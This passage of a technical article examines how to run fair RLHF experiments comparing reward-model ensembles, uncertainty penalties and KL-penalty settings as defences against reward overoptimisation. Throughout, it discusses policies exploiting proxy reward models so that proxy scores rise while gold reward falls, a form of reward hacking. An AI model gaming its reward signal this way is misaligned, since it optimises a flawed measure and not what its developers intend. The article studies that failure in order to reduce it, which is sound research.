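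Averaging is also an unlikely explanation, because if four RMs each rank pairs worse than chance, their mean normally will too. Something probably went wrong in training the single RM but not the ensemble's members. The policy runs in *UMM-RM* used RMs trained on another dataset, AlpacaFarm, so the ten-point gap does not directly apply to them. But the single RM's gold score collapsed in those runs, and the RM's accuracy is worth checking before blaming plain RLHF for the collapse.

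A fair comparison matches the accuracies of the individual RMs. An ensemble's mean is usually a little more accurate than its members, and that improvement is part of what the ensemble offers, so removing it would be unfair to the ensemble. This test doesn't work for methods such as UP-RLHF that train their members jointly. Matching accuracies also catches only large differences. The 25 RMs that Eisenstein and colleagues trained at each size had accuracies on TL;DR with a standard deviation of just 0.3 to 0.8 points, yet two of them with different pretraining would disagree on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Gao and colleagues suspected that RMs with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of data, but found only weak evidence for this.

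### Matching each member or the whole ensemble

Suppose the ensemble has five members of 1 billion parameters each. The single reward model could have 1 billion parameters, to match each member, or 5 billion, to match the total, but I don't think either choice is neutral.

 Matching each member suits a team that already has a 1-billion-parameter RM and wonders whether four more copies are worth training. It favours the ensemble, which gets five times the parameters and computation. Matching the total suits a team that has memory for 5 billion parameters and wonders how to divide it up. It favours the single RM, because a larger RM starts from a larger pretrained model, and somebody else has usually paid for the pretraining. (An experimenter can also tilt the comparison further against the ensemble by giving it smaller members than the single RM, as happened in one comparison from 2026.)

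The choice affects only the claim that ensembles beat single RMs. A test of the penalty compares two arms that use the same ensemble, so their sizes already match. For the ensemble claim, it is best to run and report both single RMs, since they can give opposite results, as they did for the smallest RMs of Eisenstein and colleagues on TL;DR. The objection that no larger pretrained model is available is also weaker now, because the Qwen 3 models in *RewardUQ* range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

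A team could also spend the cost of the ensemble on more data. Gao and colleagues found that RMs trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Beyond that, all sizes improved with more data, and larger RMs generally improved faster. More passes through the same data were no substitute:

| Training of the RM | Validation loss | Improvement on chance (0.693) |
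|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, 1 epoch | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, 4 epochs | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, 1 epoch | 0.655 | 0.038 |

The four-epoch and the 8,000-comparison RMs took the same number of training steps, but only the extra data improved the gold score. So a team can't improve a single RM just by using an ensemble's compute to train it for longer. The team needs new labels or a larger model.

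Labels from a gold RM cost almost nothing, and training a single RM on five times as many comparisons takes about as much computation as training five RMs on the original set. Experiments that use a gold RM should therefore include the single RM trained on more data. Human labels are far more expensive. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person more than four years of full-time work, and an ensemble costs little by comparison. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped as they increased the amount of data, so a team that can afford both can use both, but this doesn't show which is the better use of a fixed budget.

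Gao and colleagues obtained their scaling results with GPT-3 models of up to 3 billion parameters, at most 90,000 training comparisons and labels without noise. The Skywork models were trained on nearly 300 times as many comparisons. The direction of the trends probably still holds, but the fitted coefficients can't be used to predict how much a larger RM would help today.

### Which single reward model

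Any of the five reward models in a five-member ensemble could be used for the single-RM arm. Suppose that policies trained against each of them reach gold rewards of 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and that the ensemble's policy reaches 1.2. The ensemble's policy is 0.2 ahead of the average of the five. Compared with one picked at random, it could be anywhere from 0.6 ahead to 0.2 behind, and researchers who used only one RM could not tell where in that range their result fell.

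The average, which Coste and colleagues used, estimates what a team should expect if it trains one RM and uses it. That is the right comparison for most purposes. Picking the RM with the best validation score represents a team that trains five RMs and keeps one, which is also a sensible practice. This requires as much RM training as the ensemble but less compute for policy training. If validation scores predicted gold reward perfectly, this baseline would reach 1.4 and beat the ensemble. The evidence from Coste and colleagues is closer to the opposite case, in which validation scores predict nothing and the baseline does no better on average than a random pick.

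Picking the RM whose policy gets the highest final gold reward makes the baseline too strong. If the five RMs differ only by chance, the best of them will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.3, this selection raises the baseline's gold reward by about 0.35, an advantage the ensemble doesn't get. An experimenter can still report the best RM's result if it is clearly labelled as an upper limit.

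Averaging gold reward curves across RMs can understate the peaks that individual policies reach. Suppose one RM's policy has a gold reward of 1.0 at step 1,000 and 0.6 at step 2,000, and another's has 0.6 and then 1.0. Their average is 0.8 at both steps, although each policy reached 1.0. An ensemble that peaks at 0.9 would look better than the averaged curve, even though it is worse than either single-RM policy stopped at its best point. Coste and colleagues plot averaged curves in their main results and put the individual ones in an appendix. It is safer to report both the peak of the averaged curve (0.8 here) and the average of the individual peaks (1.0).

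### Putting the scores on one scale

The free constant in the Bradley–Terry loss can differ from prompt to prompt. It distorts the minimum, median and variance, because these compare one RM's scores with another's, but it doesn't change which policy is optimal for a single RM or for the mean.

Suppose two RMs score two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. RM 1 scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.0. RM 2 scores A at 0.2 + c and B at 0.8 + c, where c is its free constant. The table shows A's score minus B's under each rule.

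| Constant c | RM 2's scores for A and B | Mean | WCO | UWO, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 and 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| +3 | 3.2 and 3.8 | +0.2 | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| −3 | −2.8 and −2.2 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 |

With c = +3, the minimum is always RM 1's score, so worst-case optimisation (WCO) uses only RM 1, and with c = −3 it uses only RM 2. If c varies between prompts, WCO switches between single RMs for no good reason. The median has the same problem with three or more RMs, since it tends to be the score from whichever RM has the middle constant.

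The centring term from Eisenstein and colleagues removes the constant. If J(r) is the average log-probability that the RM assigns to the annotators' choices, they maximise

J(r) − η · average of [r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)]²

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one and η a small positive number. (The paper prints a plus sign before η, but that would push the sums away from zero, and the text describes the opposite.) In the example, full centring moves RM 1's scores to 0.5 and −0.5, and RM 2's to −0.3 and 0.3, whatever c was. All three rules then put A ahead by 0.2.

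*RewardUQ* includes the same term and calls it a crucial step that people often overlook, but its own hyperparameter search set the term's weight to zero for some base models. For those models, the search gave a positive weight to another term, which holds each ensemble member close to its initial parameters and may have had some of the same effect. RMs trained on ratings of single responses, such as factuality labels, have no free constant, so they don't need the correction.

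The term acts only on the training pairs, so it may leave some offset on new prompts. Gao and colleagues shift each RM after the experiments so that the SFT model's average reward is zero. This makes plots comparable but removes only one constant per RM, not one per prompt. It would be more thorough to score a few SFT responses to each prompt with every RM and subtract each RM's own average for that prompt. The experimenter can compute these averages once and reuse them in all the arms. If the averages differ a lot between RMs, part of the ensemble's variance is an artefact of the offsets.

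The spread of the scores also affects the comparison. If a gold RM labels every pair and the experimenter flips 25% of the labels at random, the probability that a given response is labelled as preferred is at most 75%, which corresponds to a score gap of log 3, or about 1.1. Without the flips, the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, so longer training tends to stretch the scores. The same β and λ can therefore impose a relatively strong penalty with one RM and a weak one with another, even when both rank responses equally well. Reporting the standard deviation of each arm's rewards on SFT responses shows these differences.

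### Cheap ensembles

Full ensembles are often too large to use in RL, so several groups have tried sharing parameters. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three designs. This group is different from the one behind AdvPO. In the table, M is the number of parameters in the base model, L the number in a scoring layer and A the number in a LoRA adapter. The last column assumes a 7-billion-parameter base model, three members and adapters with 0.5% as many parameters as the base.

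| Design | Parameters for k members | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | k(M + L) | 21 billion |
| One base model with several scoring layers ("heads") | M + kL | barely over 7 billion |
| One base model with several LoRA adapters | M + kL + kA | 7.1 billion |

The multi-head design also needs only one pass through the base model to score a response, whereas each LoRA adapter needs its own.

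Linear heads on one base model may not disagree usefully. If the base model is frozen, the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in each head's weights, so training moves all the heads towards the same solution wherever the data constrain them. Their initial differences persist only in directions along which the training responses never vary. Training the base model too complicates this argument, but the concern remains because the heads still receive identical features.

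Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, nevertheless found that an RM with three heads did about as well as an ensemble of three full RMs. They used 1.3-billion-parameter models for the policy and the RMs, a 6.7-billion-parameter gold RM, and the minimum score as the reward in both arms. But they trained each full RM for three epochs and the multi-head RM for only one. They present the shorter training as a saving, saying that one epoch was enough for the multi-head RM and that the full ensemble did best with three.

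The mismatch could favour either arm. Three epochs may have made the full RMs more accurate or let them memorise noisy labels. Further training would probably also have made the heads more alike, so the multi-head arm might have done worse with three epochs. Running both designs at one epoch and at three would show which arm the mismatch favours, and how much of the saving comes from the design and how much from shorter training. Having only three members may also have handicapped the full ensemble. Ahmed and colleagues stopped at three because, they write, earlier work found no gain from four or five, but Coste and colleagues reported a noticeable gap between three members and four.

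Zhang and colleagues preferred LoRA, but their comparison is also mismatched. Adapters alone performed poorly, so the team first trained the whole base model on a preference dataset with noisy labels, then trained the adapters on a second dataset labelled by people. The other designs used both datasets without this division into phases, so some of LoRA's advantage might come from training on the human labels last. The advantage is also small. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 ± 0.12 and the multi-head ensemble scored 4.20 ± 0.10.

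Zhang and colleagues couldn't load the full ensemble during PPO, so they compared it with the head and LoRA ensembles only in best-of-n, where it matched the LoRA ensemble. (Their MT-Bench results list a full ensemble among the PPO-trained policies, which is hard to reconcile with this.) Best-of-n is a reasonable fallback when memory rules out the full ensemble in PPO. For RL, the single-RM arm should then be one RM with a single head or a single adapter, trained by the same procedure as the ensemble.

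In their tests, subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean reward did about as well as using the mean alone. This is weak evidence against penalties in general, because the low-compute ensemble members may have been too similar for the penalty to make much difference.

### How good are the uncertainty estimates?

A penalty can't do better than the uncertainty estimate it uses. To measure the weak relationship between uncertainty and error mentioned earlier, Gleave and Irving trained an RM on the full TL;DR dataset of human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those predictions. Because they knew the correct probability for every pair, they could measure each ensemble's error exactly and compare it with the disagreement among its members.

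The rank correlation between error and ensemble disagreement was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, which explains about 13% of the variance. Larger reward models did modestly better. The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement was a poor guide to which individual predictions were unreliable.

Most ensembles in RLHF have three to five members, so 0.25 is the more relevant figure. The test differs from RLHF in two ways. First, Gleave and Irving measured disagreement about the probability that one summary beats another, which the free constant can't affect. A penalty uses disagreement about the score of a single response, so its estimates could be even worse without centring. Second, they tested on existing summaries, not on the output of a policy that had been exploiting an RM, where disagreement might be more informative. Eisenstein and colleagues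 found that RMs' scores for a policy's responses increasingly diverged as RLHF went on, particularly at low β. But they also warn that a policy can move so far from the training data that all the RMs make the same mistake.

*RewardUQ* tested newer and larger models. It covers four methods:

- 20 small neural networks on top of a frozen base model
- 8 LoRA adapters
- a policy trained directly on preferences, scored 20 times with different parts of its last layer switched off at random
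- a Bayesian linear scoring layer, whose uncertainty formula closely resembles AdvPO's

The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 preference pairs, then also trained on two others of 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. They tested all the RMs on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons. Each RM gives a response an interval, its score plus or minus a multiple of the uncertainty, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The main measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes:

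confident correct / (correct + 0.2 · wrong) − confident wrong / (wrong + 0.2 · correct)

If a reward model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, 40 of them confidently, and makes 2 of its 20 mistakes confidently, it scores 40/84 − 2/36 = 0.42. With 10 confident mistakes instead of 2, it would score 0.20.

The Bayesian layer performed best in most settings but worse than the small networks on UltraFeedback. The two methods that freeze the base model benefited most from starting with a preference-tuned model. When they started from a generic model, they did worse than LoRA and dropout. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence.

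Calibration looked good. For the two base models examined most closely, predicted probabilities were off by less than 0.1 on average, and the bounds by less than 0.01. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure penalises only bounds that are too narrow, so an RM with wide enough bounds on every prediction would get a perfect score.

*RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices, especially starting with models tuned for reward modelling. If so, some of the disappointing results for penalties may reflect poor uncertainty estimates, and comparing a penalty based on a weak estimate with well-tuned plain RLHF would be unfair to the penalty. But *RewardUQ* deliberately included no RL experiments, so its ranking doesn't show which method makes the best penalty.

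Before training any penalised policy, an experimenter can check whether the ensemble disagrees more on responses it overrates. This takes little compute because the plain run already supplies responses from before and after the policy began to overoptimise, and they only need to be scored with the centred ensemble and the gold RM. If disagreement is no higher on the overrated responses, no value of λ is likely to help much.

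### A checklist for the reward models

- Train every RM on the same comparisons, with the same flipped labels if there are any, and from the same base model.
- Use the same number of epochs for all of them, or show that the difference doesn't matter.
- Report the held-out accuracy of each RM and of the ensemble's mean, with the number of test pairs. Investigate any RM near or below 50%.
- For a claim about ensembles, include a single RM that matches one member and another that matches the total size.
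- If labels are synthetic, add a single RM trained on as many times more data as the ensemble has members.
- Train a policy against each member separately and report the average and the range, including the average of the peaks.
- Remove the free constant before taking a minimum, median or variance, and check the remaining offsets on SFT responses.
- Report the standard deviation of the reward in each arm.
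- Compare a cheap ensemble with a single RM of the same kind, and with a full ensemble at least in best-of-n.
- Measure how well the uncertainty predicts the RM's errors on responses from an overoptimised policy.

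## Setting the strength of the KL penalty

With the same β, the KL term can hold one arm much closer to the SFT model than the other, even if both arms use the same reward models and code. The KL term is traded off against the reward, so its strength depends on how large β is relative to the spread of the rewards, and an uncertainty penalty changes that spread.

### Equal β, unequal restraint

The optimal policy depends only on the reward divided by β, so multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c.

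As a rough estimate, if the rewards of the SFT model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the SFT model is s²/(2β²) nats. This is because weighting the responses by exp(r/β) raises the mean reward by s²/β and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, and the KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation s is the squared difference between their means divided by 2s². With s = 1 and β = 0.2, the divergence is 12.5 nats.

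Suppose the ensemble's mean score has a standard deviation of 1 across responses, and the penalty, λ times the ensemble's variance, has a standard deviation of 0.5. The spread of the penalised reward depends on how the mean score and the penalty correlate.

| Reward | Correlation of mean and penalty | s | KL at β = 0.2 | β that gives 12.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | n/a | 1.00 | 12.5 | 0.20 |
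| Penalised | +0.6 | 0.81 | 8.1 | 0.16 |
| Penalised | 0 | 1.12 | 15.6 | 0.22 |
| Penalised | −0.6 | 1.36 | 23.1 | 0.27 |

The correlation is positive if the RMs disagree most about the responses they score highly, and negative if they disagree most about the ones they score poorly. So at the same β, the penalised policy may drift much less than the plain one or nearly twice as far. Real rewards aren't normally distributed and runs usually stop short of the optimum, so the exact figures mean little, but the direction of the effect should hold.

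The uncertainty penalty can also grow during training. With 25% label noise, Coste and colleagues saw the ensemble's variance rise about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the ensemble's mean reward, but only about 20% under UWO with λ = 0.1. A penalty that rises as the policy drifts works partly as a second KL term. If the average penalty grows by 0.02 for each extra nat of KL, an uncertainty-penalised arm with β = 0.01 loses about 0.03 of reward per nat, much like a mean-aggregation arm with β = 0.03.

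Rescaling the reward helps with its starting spread. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) shifted and scaled their reward model so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's responses. In a comparison, the experimenter would do this to each arm's complete reward, after subtracting any uncertainty penalty. GRPO similarly divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, but it does not divide the KL term, so in raw reward units β is multiplied by that standard deviation, which varies from prompt to prompt.

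Even identical arms can drift by different amounts. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore let β vary, with a controller that steers the policy towards a target KL:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

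With a target of 10 nats and a current KL of 15, the raw error is 0.5. The limit cuts it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, and 35 such updates in a row double it. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used targets of 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text. For summarisation it kept β fixed, at 0.03 on TL;DR and 0.1 on news articles.

### Three protocols

An experimenter can give every arm the same β, tune β separately for each arm, or run each arm at many values of β and compare the reward–KL frontiers. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, report four runs that show how much the choice matters. Their method, PET, fine-tunes an ordinary RM against a best-of-64 sampler. This lowers the scores of the responses the sampler picks, relative to those of a reference policy, while keeping the RM accurate on the preference data.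 They then trained 1-billion-parameter policies on TL;DR using PPO, with and without a KL term, and used a language model to judge how often the summaries beat the human-written ones.

| β | Ordinary RM | Pessimistic RM | Difference in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40.2% at 9.2 nats | 36.0% at 11.6 nats | −4.2 points |
| 0 | 7.2% at 192.6 nats | 40.8% at 114.0 nats | +33.6 points |

Pessimism looks harmful at a shared β of 0.05 and hugely successful at a shared β of 0. If each arm uses whichever of the two values suits it better, pessimism is ahead by 0.6 points.

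A team may reasonably want to know what happens when it adds a penalty to an existing recipe and changes nothing else. Sharing β shows this, but only for that recipe. The same danger appears in a milder form in the TL;DR runs of Eisenstein and colleagues, where the total gain fell from 0.83 to 0.15 once each arm used its own best β.

Tuning β separately for each arm is the better protocol for deciding which method to use. The main check is whether the best value lies at the edge of the range tested. If the plain arm did best at the largest β tried, a larger one might have been better still. Each arm should also get the same number of tuning runs. This protocol yields only one score per arm, so it gives little idea of why one arm won.

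A frontier gives more of an idea. Take the two RL curves from the previous section, gold reward = d · (1 − b·log d) with b = 0.5 for the plain arm and b = 0.4 for the penalised one:

| KL (nats) | Plain arm | Penalised arm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 7.4 (plain arm's peak) | 1.36 | 1.63 | 0.27 |
| 20 (penalised arm's peak) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 0.67 |

Comparing the peaks gives a gap of 0.43. Comparing the arms at a single matched KL, for instance by using the controller, can give any gap from 0 to 0.67, depending on the target. Matching KL is fairer than matching β for seeing how well each arm performs at a given amount of drift, but drift isn't usually harmful in itself. A team that wants good summaries should compare the peaks, and can use the rest of the frontier to understand them.

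Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, used the frontier protocol to compare PPO with their own algorithm, KLQ, on TL;DR and Anthropic HH. They trained 1-billion-parameter policies at a range of β values and plotted the final RM score against the final KL on held-out prompts. The two frontiers nearly coincided. Neither rose steadily with KL, which Brown and colleagues took as a sign of considerable noise between runs. One run took about five hours on four A100 GPUs, so two arms at five values of β with three seeds each would need about 600 GPU-hours at this model size.

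Their vertical axis was the score from the RM used in training. That score shows how well an algorithm optimises its objective, but it can't reveal overoptimisation, so a test of an uncertainty penalty needs to plot gold reward instead. The proxy frontier may have missed something even in their own comparison, because GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses at every β they tested, but that evidence is also weak because it comes from only 32 prompts per task.

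The same β can lead to different KL in different runs, so each run should be plotted as its own point at its measured KL rather than averaged with the other runs at that β. Stopping a run too early will also make its arm's frontier appear too low.

An experimenter can preview part of a frontier without training any policies. On a task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy's reward by sampling many responses from the starting model and weighting them by exp(r/β). Their PPO policies fell well short of this estimate after 2 million episodes, though longer training closed most of the gap. An experimenter could similarly sample several thousand SFT responses, weight them using each arm's own reward, and compute the weighted gold score and the KL. This only works at low KL, because at higher KL a handful of responses carry nearly all the weight.

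### Can pessimism replace the KL term?

Xu and colleagues conclude that a policy trained on a pessimistic RM needs no KL regularisation. Their runs show that such a policy can work without it, with a wide gap in the results (40.8% against 7.2%). It is less clear whether dropping the KL term brings any benefit.

The plain arm and the regularised version of the pessimistic arm both used a single β of 0.05. The drop from 40.8% to 36.0% suggests that 0.05 is probably too strong for the pessimistic RM. A β of 0.005 might beat both. Over two seeds, PET without the KL term averaged 41.4 ± 0.6% and ordinary PPO with it averaged 40.5 ± 0.3%, a difference not much larger than the noise.

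Some of their other results favour PET more strongly. When the judge compared the two methods' summaries directly, it preferred PET's 57.2% of the time in both seeds. On IMDB, where the policy continues film reviews in a positive tone and the true reward is known, PET scored 96.1 ± 2.2 and ordinary PPO 92.0 ± 0.2. A search over β for the plain arm would show how much of these leads remains against a tuned baseline. In the direct comparison on TL;DR, PET was about level (51.2 ± 1.2%) with direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference pairs without a separate RM.

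"Without regularisation" also needs qualification, because the PPO runs lasted one epoch and, as Gao and colleagues note, PPO's clipping makes the KL from the initial policy grow much more slowly than it otherwise would. Xu and colleagues' theorem covers best-of-n policies that stay within the range of the preference data. It does not cover a PPO policy at 114 nats, which is much further from the SFT model than the best-of-64 sampler used in the fine-tuning, at about 3 nats.

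I think this supports including β = 0 in the penalised arm's search, but not removing the KL term from the plain arm, which collapsed without it.

### The PPO results of Coste and colleagues

Coste and colleagues tuned β for each method. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy for 3,000 PPO steps against their 44-million-parameter reward models, with 25% label noise.

With no KL term, WCO and UWO reached a higher final gold reward than the other methods but still overoptimised somewhat. At β = 0.01 both stopped overoptimising, with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to stop overoptimising, which greatly reduced its gold reward.

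In their main comparison, Coste and colleagues gave each method the β with the best final gold reward. That was 0.1 for mean aggregation and 0.01 for everything else, including UWO and the single RMs. Plain RLHF was therefore not run at 0.2 against UWO at 0.01, which would have been unfair to it. The single RMs did best at 0.01 even though that β didn't prevent overoptimisation. The twentyfold difference is in the β each method needs to prevent a decline, which, as in best-of-n, is a separate question from which method performs best.

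The penalised methods also won the main comparison. UWO's final responses beat those of the single-RM policies 63.0% of the time with label noise and 60.2% without, with standard deviations of about 3 points. Averaging doesn't explain all of this advantage, because with 1.3-billion-parameter RMs and 6,000 steps, mean aggregation won 56.2% of the time and UWO won 63.1%.

With label noise, the best β for mean aggregation was ten times the best β for UWO, so using 0.01 for both would have made mean aggregation look worse than necessary and exaggerated the effect of the uncertainty penalty. Without label noise, 0.01 was best for all four methods and sharing it would have done no harm, but finding that out required a search.

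Across the whole range of β, WCO and UWO matched or beat the average of the single RMs, with the largest leads at small β. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice of β. The sweep used only one PPO seed per setting because Coste and colleagues had seen little variation between seeds. Given what Ziegler and colleagues found, other experimenters should check how much their results vary between seeds before relying on just one.

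### A better frontier or an earlier stop

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against an RM of the same size at several values of β. At a given KL from the starting policy, the gold reward was the same for every β. A larger β made the KL level off sooner, so it acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They therefore set β to zero in all their other experiments, though they warn that their finding about the penalty could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

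If the finding holds generally, tuning β can bring plain RLHF to the peak of its gold curve but can't raise the peak. The results of Coste and colleagues fit this only partly. Some β between 0.01 and 0.2 should have kept a single-RM policy near its peak and beaten both of those values. Perhaps they didn't try values close enough together, or the five RMs peak at different KL divergences, so no single β suits them all.

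The frontier can distinguish two possible effects of an uncertainty penalty that final scores alone can't. If the penalised arm's points fall on the mean-aggregation arm's curve, the penalty is only stopping the policy earlier, as a larger β would. If they fall above the curve, the penalty is steering the policy towards better responses.

KL is an imperfect measure because it increases even when a policy changes in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, such as a harmless shift in phrasing. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and RL looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy score instead of KL. For a penalised arm and its mean-aggregation baseline, the unpenalised mean of the ensemble can serve as the shared proxy. The case for the penalty is much stronger if the penalised arm has higher gold reward both at the same KL and at the same mean score.

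### Can β determine λ?

Hahami and colleagues propose a way to avoid tuning λ. Suppose our knowledge of a response's true reward takes the form of a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The imagined adversary in their formula pays β′ for every nat of KL divergence between this distribution and the worse one that replaces it. The adversary's best choice is a normal distribution with the same variance and a mean that is lower by some amount δ. The divergence is then δ²/(2σ²), so the adversary minimises

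μ − δ + β′ · δ²/(2σ²)

The derivative with respect to δ is zero at δ = σ²/β′. Putting this back in gives

μ − σ²/β′ + σ²/(2β′) = μ − σ²/(2β′)

This is UWO with λ = 1/(2β′). If the adversary's penalty coefficient β′ equals the policy's KL coefficient β, then λ = 1/(2β), and only one coefficient is left to tune. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal for simplicity but say they need not be.

At β = 0.01, the rule gives λ = 50. Coste and colleagues used λ from 0.1 to 0.5, which corresponds to β′ from 5 down to 1, or 500 down to 100 times their β.

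Different reward units can't explain this gap. If all rewards double, training stays the same only if β doubles and λ halves, so the product λβ doesn't depend on the units. The tied rule fixes this product at 0.5, while for Coste and colleagues it was 0.001 to 0.005.

Part of the gap comes from assuming a normal distribution. Response A from the first section had scores of 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1 and −0.6, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1.12. With λ = 50 its reward is 1.5 − 56 = −54.5, although no RM scored it below −0.6. The general formula, which doesn't assume normality, is

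−β′ · log(average of exp(−Rᵢ/β′))

For the same five scores and β′ = 0.01, it gives −0.58, almost the lowest score. So at a β this small, the theory leads to WCO. WCO with β = 0.01 worked well for Coste and colleagues, so their results don't contradict the theory as much as the two values of λ suggest.

Hahami and colleagues point out that the normal formula can fall below the ensemble's minimum at small β, but still recommend it as the default for small ensembles. That seems risky at β = 0.01. The lowest of five normal scores is on average 1.16σ below the mean, and the penalty σ²/(2β) is larger than that once σ exceeds about 0.023.

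Calibration could account for more of the gap. The formula assumes that σ² is the real uncertainty about the reward, but the variance of five RMs may be far from it. If free constants in the scores or random differences between training runs make the standard deviation ten times too large, the right λ is a hundred times smaller. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may be compensating for such errors. Mistakes that all the RMs share would instead require a larger λ.

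A large λ also magnifies sampling error. Suppose the true standard deviation is 0.1, so the variance is 0.01. With λ = 50 the penalty should be 0.5, but a variance estimated from five RMs has a typical error of 71%, so the penalty will often be off by 0.35. With λ = 0.5 the same error shifts the reward by 0.0035.

Finally, β = 0.01 may have had little effect on how far the policies moved. By the rough formula above, a reward with a standard deviation of 1 would put the optimal policy 5,000 nats from the SFT model, but most of Coste and colleagues' runs stayed below 150. The number of steps, the learning rate and the clipping probably restrained the policy more than β did. If so, β is a poor guide to how pessimistic the reward should be.

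Tuning β and λ separately is safer for now. Under the tied rule, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 strengthens the KL term tenfold and also cuts λ from 50 to 5, so we can't tell from a sweep over β which change helped. A grid over both coefficients avoids this, and its λ = 0 column is the mean-aggregation arm. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ gave similar results, so the grid can probably be coarser in λ than in β. Tied pairs are still worth including for an RM that outputs a well-calibrated normal distribution, such as one with a Bayesian scoring layer.

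### Where the KL term goes

The same β can also mean different things because of how the code computes the KL term. Write ℓ for log(π / π_SFT) on a sampled response. There are three common estimators, which John Schulman, one of PPO's inventors, compared in a 2020 blog post:

- the log ratio, ℓ, which equals the KL divergence on average but can be negative for a single sample
- half its square, ℓ²/2, which is never negative but doesn't equal the KL divergence on average
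- Schulman's third, exp(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ, which is never negative and is also correct on average

The code can subtract β times the KL estimate from the reward, treating it as a fixed number, or add the same term to the loss and differentiate it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) examines the log ratio and Schulman's third estimator in both places. Only the log ratio in the reward gives an unbiased gradient of the KL divergence over whole responses. Two of the other three combinations made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

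The table helps explain this by showing how the KL penalty affects a sampled response's log-probability. Positive entries lower the response's probability, and β multiplies every entry. At ℓ = 3 the policy is 20 times as likely as the SFT model to generate the response, and at ℓ = −3 it is a twentieth as likely.

| KL term | Pull | ℓ = 0.1 | ℓ = 3 | ℓ = −3 | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio in the reward | ℓ | 0.1 | 3 | −3 | Stable |
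| Log ratio in the loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Unstable |
| Schulman's third in the reward | exp(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ | 0.005 | 2.05 | 16.1 | Unstable |
| Schulman's third in the loss | 1 − exp(−ℓ) | 0.095 | 0.95 | −19.1 | Stable |

Putting the log ratio in the loss pushes every sampled response down equally. These pushes cancel out on average over the policy's own samples, so they add noise without restraining the policy. Putting Schulman's third KL estimator in the reward penalises most heavily the responses that the policy already writes much less often than the reference model does, which makes them even rarer.

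GRPO usually puts Schulman's third estimator in the loss. This trains stably, but its pull on an overused response never exceeds 1, however overused the response is. At ℓ = 3, the pull is less than a third of that from the log ratio in the reward. Overoptimisation consists largely of overusing responses that the RM overrates, so a GRPO arm may get much less restraint than a PPO arm with the same β on the responses where restraint matters most. In practice, the code usually applies these formulas to each token. ℓ is small for most tokens, so the difference is mostly slight, but it can still be large at the tokens the policy has changed most.

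Half the squared log ratio in the loss pulls with strength ℓ, as does the log ratio in the reward, so the full square in UP-RLHF pulls twice as hard. Zhai and colleagues moved the KL term out of the reward so that it wouldn't interfere with the uncertainty penalty. That aim is sensible, but all arms, including the baseline, should use the same estimator in the same place, or the experimenter should tune β from scratch for each one.

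### Why KL axes may not match

The estimators also appear on the horizontal axes of plots. Suppose a response has 50 tokens, and at each one the SFT model chooses between two words with equal probability, while the policy chooses the first word 90% of the time. The true KL divergence per token is

0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats

or 18.4 nats for the response. Here is what different papers might plot for this one policy:

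| Quantity on the axis | Value |
|---|---|
| Log ratio, whole response | 18.4 |
| Log ratio, average per token | 0.37 |
| Half the squared log ratio, summed over tokens | 14.2 |
| Half the squared log ratio, whole response | 180 |

The last figure is so large because the log ratio of a whole response is around 18, and half of 18 squared is 162. Variation between responses adds the rest.

Coste and colleagues plotted half the squared log ratio and cut most curves off at 150. Their formula fits either of the last two rows. If they squared the log ratio of whole responses, 150 corresponds to a log ratio of about 17 nats. If they squared it token by token, 150 corresponds to about 190 nats for a policy like the one above. So it isn't safe to compare the position of a peak in their plots with one from Gao and colleagues, or to use it as a KL target for a new run.

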